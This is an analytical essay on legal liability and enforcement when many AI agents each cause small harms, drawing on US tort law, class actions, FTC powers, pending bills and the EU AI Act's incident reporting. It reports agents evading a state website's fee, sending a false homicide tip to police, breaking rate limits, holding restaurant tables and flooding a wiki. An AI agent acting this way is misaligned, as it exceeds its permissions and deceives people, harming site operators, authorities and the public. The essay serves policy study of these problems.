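Web Bot Auth needs no central registry, since any operator can publish a key at its own address, but the companies that decide which signatures to trust hold the power. Crawlbase observes that Cloudflare added the protocol to its list of verified bots on the same day that it began to block AI crawlers by default and opened its pay-per-crawl trial. One company could then both check a crawler's identity and handle payment for its access. Crawlbase's business depends on crawling, so it has a reason to object, but the dates support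 its concern. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar danger in any central enforcement system, because whoever captures it could disable the safeguards or use them against others.

Signing also reduces anonymity, as Meunier and Major acknowledge. They recommend keys that represent a company or a role, which protects a user who shares a company's key with a million others. This does little to protect someone who runs an assistant on her own computer and signs with an address that only she uses. The sites she visits could recognise her and compare their records. A journalist who investigates a company, or a patient who looks up an illness, may have good reason to avoid such tracking.

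Meunier and Major stress that a site cannot infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, since the sender may be a person, an honest program or an evasive one. The site can still protect itself by giving unsigned visitors a small free allowance and signed operators a larger one. For example, a server that handles 100 requests a second could reserve 20 for unsigned visitors. An operator that hid thousands of agents among the unsigned visitors could not slow signed traffic, but it could still crowd out the people who most need to stay anonymous.

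## Who is legally responsible when harm is spread over many agents?

Blocking an agent from a website does not compensate victims for harm it has already done. To recover a loss, a victim needs a court or a public authority, which can hold a person or company responsible but not the agent itself. Dickinson Wright explains that US agency law treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it. In 2024 a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. Deployers are therefore responsible in principle for what their agents do, but a victim will rarely win a claim over one small violation among many.

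### Why ordinary claims fail

A claim is worth bringing only if it is likely to recover more than it costs. Cases about AI tend to be expensive, because the plaintiff has to pay expert witnesses and fight for access to the defendant's software and records. The average restaurant in Resos' count lost about $2,900 a year to no-shows. Hardly any lawyer would take a case for that amount, even if a single defendant had caused the whole loss.

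The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, sets the $5,000 minimum for private claims. The federal government may reach that sum by adding up losses from a related course of conduct against several computers, but a private plaintiff may not. If one operator's agents cost 1,000 small websites $50 each, prosecutors could count $50,000, while a website that sued alone would be $4,950 short. The act also generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which Dickinson Wright considers hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing.

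Shared causation is a separate obstacle, because courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If 600 agents evade the rate limit of a database that fails above 500, the deployer of any one agent can truthfully say that the database would have failed anyway. Courts make an exception where several causes would each have been enough, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely cited summary of US law, extends the exception to causes that are sufficient only in combination, but it excuses a defendant whose contribution was trivial. The deployer of one agent in 600 has a good chance of being excused, but a developer whose model runs 300 of them does not, because the database would have stayed up without those 300.

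The plaintiff also has to find out whom to sue. US courts allow suits against unnamed defendants, and a judge can order a hosting company to identify its customer. Identifying the defendant this way takes time and money, though it takes less of both when operators sign their agents' requests.

Some remedies help with small losses and others with large numbers of violators:

| Remedy | Can it add up small losses? | Can it deal with many unconnected violators? |
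|---|---|---|
| Class action | Yes | Rarely, since it needs a common defendant |
| Statutory damages | They remove the need to prove each loss | No, unless someone sues each violator |
| Public enforcement | Yes | Only a few of them |
| Liability for developers | Yes, combined with a class action or public enforcement | Yes, if their agents share a model |
| Reports of serious incidents | Not if each incident must be serious | No |

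### Class actions

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. This gathers many victims into one case but doesn't do the same for the violators. Although the restaurants in Resos' count lost about $7 million between them, enough to fund a good deal of litigation, a class action against the tens of thousands of guests who failed to turn up would be hopeless. US rules allow a plaintiff to sue a class of defendants, but this is rare, and every deployer would have its own account of what it told its agent to do.

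A class also needs a question that the court can answer for all its members at once. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class of female employees who alleged discrimination, largely because many separate managers had decided pay and promotions. If one algorithm had made those decisions, the employees could have challenged its design. Tenants rely on this kind of common cause in recent antitrust suits, which accuse landlords across the United States of handing their pricing to software from one company, RealPage. The landlords reply that the software only made recommendations, so each of them still decided for itself.

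Correlated behaviour suits a class action well because the claims can share a common question. If a popular model has learned to hold spare tables, every restaurant harmed can ask whether the developer was careless in training or testing it. If individual deployers told their agents to hold the tables, there may be no common fault to prove. Personalisation also makes a class action harder, because when an assistant treats each user and restaurant differently, the facts differ across thousands of claims.

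Sometimes a group can prove harm that none of its members could prove alone. Suppose late cancellations rise from 10,000 to 12,000 a year after an assistant becomes popular, and a careful study attributes the extra 2,000 to the assistant. A restaurant with one late cancellation can show only a one-in-six chance that the assistant caused it, while civil courts usually require better than even odds. All the restaurants together can show that the assistant caused 2,000 cancellations. The calculation is sound, but judges have often hesitated to rely on statistics in this way, and lawmakers may have to direct them to do so.

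Contracts exclude many victims from class actions. US courts enforce clauses that require private arbitration and forbid class actions, so a restaurant that accepted such a clause in a booking platform's terms may have given up its right to join a class action against the platform. People who never agreed to any terms, such as the moderator of the German wiki, keep that right. Class actions also come only after the harm, and lawyers who expect a fee from a quick settlement may accept too little for the class.

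### Statutory damages

A legislature can spare victims from proving small losses by setting a fixed sum for each violation, known as statutory damages. These can also deter violations that seldom lead to a claim. If a violation is worth 5 cents to the violator and one in 1,000 leads to a payment, the sum, like a fine, has to be more than $50 to deter it.

A class action changes this calculation, because all the claims succeed or fail together. Suppose a developer's ten million agents each commit one such violation, for a total gain of $500,000. At $50 per violation, a class that covered them all would win $500 million. The legislature chose a high figure to make up for violations that go unpunished, but that reason doesn't apply when the class covers every violation.

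Illinois's biometric privacy law has exposed companies to very large damages for repeated small violations. It provides $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's supreme court ruled that a company violates the law every time it scans a fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, who did not have to show that the scans had hurt them. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

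Critics of statutory damages fear suits over technical breaches that hurt nobody. Agents could commit many such breaches. At its usual pace, the steakhouse agent could commit 144,000 in a month, possibly without slowing the booking site at all. A cap per victim prevents absurd totals, but once the cap is reached, further breaches against that victim add no damages. It would be better to set damages close to the typical harm where a class action can cover nearly all the violations, and to reserve high multiples of that harm for violations that are hard to find. Federal courts require a concrete injury whatever sum a statute sets, so a site that lost nothing might have to sue in a state court, if it could sue at all.

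### Public enforcement

Public authorities can act even when no victim has a claim worth bringing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, may act against a practice that causes substantial injury, and under its 1980 policy statement a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. This power comes closer than any private claim to fitting the problem.

The FTC is already investigating AI firms and has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had evaded a required fee for public data on a state government website and had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. It later confirmed that the state was Georgia. Each incident alone might justify only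 a few hours of an official's time, but an investigator who can demand the company's records can ask how often such incidents happen.

State attorneys general can also combine their cases. In August 2026, 52 attorneys general from states and territories settled claims that Meta had harmed children on social media, and Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company also accepted an independent auditor and changes to its platforms for teenagers. An order to change a product would probably do more than a payment here, because it would apply to every copy of a model. But Meta was one large company with a well-known product, and the same 52 offices would not have the capacity to pursue a million people who run booking assistants.

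Authorities with limited staff tend to pursue violations that are obvious, serious or easy to prove, and new laws may encourage this. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026 under which a court could block a model only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The damage would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. If each violation did 5 cents of harm, it would take 20 billion of them to reach $1 billion, and most of the small violations discussed here would not involve any of those three causes anyway. After criticism from AI safety advocates, Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

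Political support for enforcement is also uncertain. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Private suits have the advantage of not depending on who holds office.

### Deployers, developers and the bills before Congress

California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. For small violations, these defences are stronger than the one AB 316 removes, so the law helps most when the victim has already traced a substantial loss to a particular company.

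The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would extend the federal hacking law to agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either one.

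The rule for developers would suit harm spread over many agents, because it depends on what a developer knew about its model, which is the same however many copies are running. But the bill covers only hacking, which does not include holding ten tables and may not include crawling public pages too fast. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* gives Hawley's examples, which are a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank that has to shut down.

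The bill had not passed by 9 November. If it does not pass before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), it will lapse and the senators will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI.

The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by a faulty one could bring product liability claims, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Whether a model's design is faulty is another question common to all its copies. The AI AGENT Act leaves open who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm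 gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected.

Developers are using contracts to move responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes a major provider whose new terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, objects that such terms put liability on firms with little ability to test or repair the model. These contracts do not bind a restaurant that never signed them, so the restaurant can still sue the developer. But if the customer has promised to repay whatever the developer loses, the developer has less reason to fix the model.

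### Dividing liability among several companies

One task may involve agents from several companies. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that AB 316 and similar laws are written for a single agent. Suppose a travel assistant from company X passes part of a job to a search agent from company Y, which calls a booking agent from company Z. The agents choose one another as they work, without a person picking the combination. AB 316 stops each company from blaming the AI's autonomy but doesn't settle which of them should pay.

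Srinivasan suggests three possible rules. Suppose the agents together cause a loss of $9,000, and a court would put two thirds of the fault on company X:

- Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $9,000 from any of the three, and that company has to recover the rest from the others.
- Under proportional fault, company X owes $6,000 and the other two owe $3,000 between them. The victim bears the loss if one of them can't pay.
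- Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer of the agent that directed the work is primarily responsible unless it shows that the fault lies elsewhere.

The presumption is probably best for small losses, because the victim needs to identify only the company it dealt with. X knows more about the other agents than the victim does, and can refuse to work with agents whose developers won't share the cost. Proportional fault is fairer to X but requires evidence about each agent's part, which could easily cost more than $9,000 to gather.

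Srinivasan also wants the law to require a record of every handoff between agents, including the instructions, the result and the developer's identity. Keeping these records would be less intrusive than constant inspection if companies opened them only in a dispute.

None of these rules would resolve the case of thousands of agents that never dealt with one another. Courts have an older rule for harm whose source nobody can identify. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken a drug during pregnancy that many firms sold in identical form, and nobody could tell whose pills had injured the daughter. The California Supreme Court allowed her to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. Under the same rule, if untraceable agents did $10,000 of damage to a database, a developer with 60% of the market would owe $6,000. The developers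 together would pay $10,000, whereas under an ambient penalty each could owe that much.

The analogy is imperfect because models, unlike the pills, are not all equally dangerous. A developer whose agents never break rate limits would pay for harm caused by agents that do. Dividing liability by each developer's share of the violations that investigators can trace would be better, provided that they also trace agents without recognisable names.

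### Human agents and AI agents

Companies have long offered bonuses, checked work, and dismissed or sued those who break the rules to get employees and contractors to do as they are told. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that these methods may be less effective on AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret and work at unprecedented speed and scale.

The evidence on monitoring supports this. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports Senate subcommittee testimony by Chris Painter, president of the research organisation METR. He said that people often cannot closely supervise agents at the speed and volume at which they work, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. The laboratory games suggest that incentives are less reliable too.

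This is a reason to hold companies liable, since they do respond to money. It also limits what liability can achieve, because a manager who cannot explain why an agent broke a rule may not know how to stop it from doing so again, however large the fine. The company can still take away the agent's ability to write to websites, or run fewer agents. Kolt proposes combining liability with new technical and legal infrastructure that makes agents' activity more visible.

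### Incidents that are serious only in total

Authorities can only act on harm they know about, so Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. High-risk systems typically include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An assistant that books restaurant tables or a research agent that searches the web would usually not be classed as high-risk.

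Critics of the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 object that it assumes one system and one event. Suppose five suppliers' agents each send 200 requests a second to a hospital's appointment server that can handle 900. The server fails, though it could have handled the requests from any four of the five. Each supplier's records show moderate traffic and no malfunction. A supplier's duty to report depends on a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its own system and the incident, so each supplier can conclude that it has nothing to report. The hospital knows its server failed but not whose agents were responsible.

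Harm that builds up slowly is even easier to miss. The agents on the German wiki made about 18,000 posts, and no single post would have been a serious incident under any of the definitions. Regulators could require suppliers to count recurring violations, including those too small to report individually, and report the totals every few months. If five suppliers each reported 4,000 violations, the authority would know there were 20,000, which no supplier could work out from its own records.
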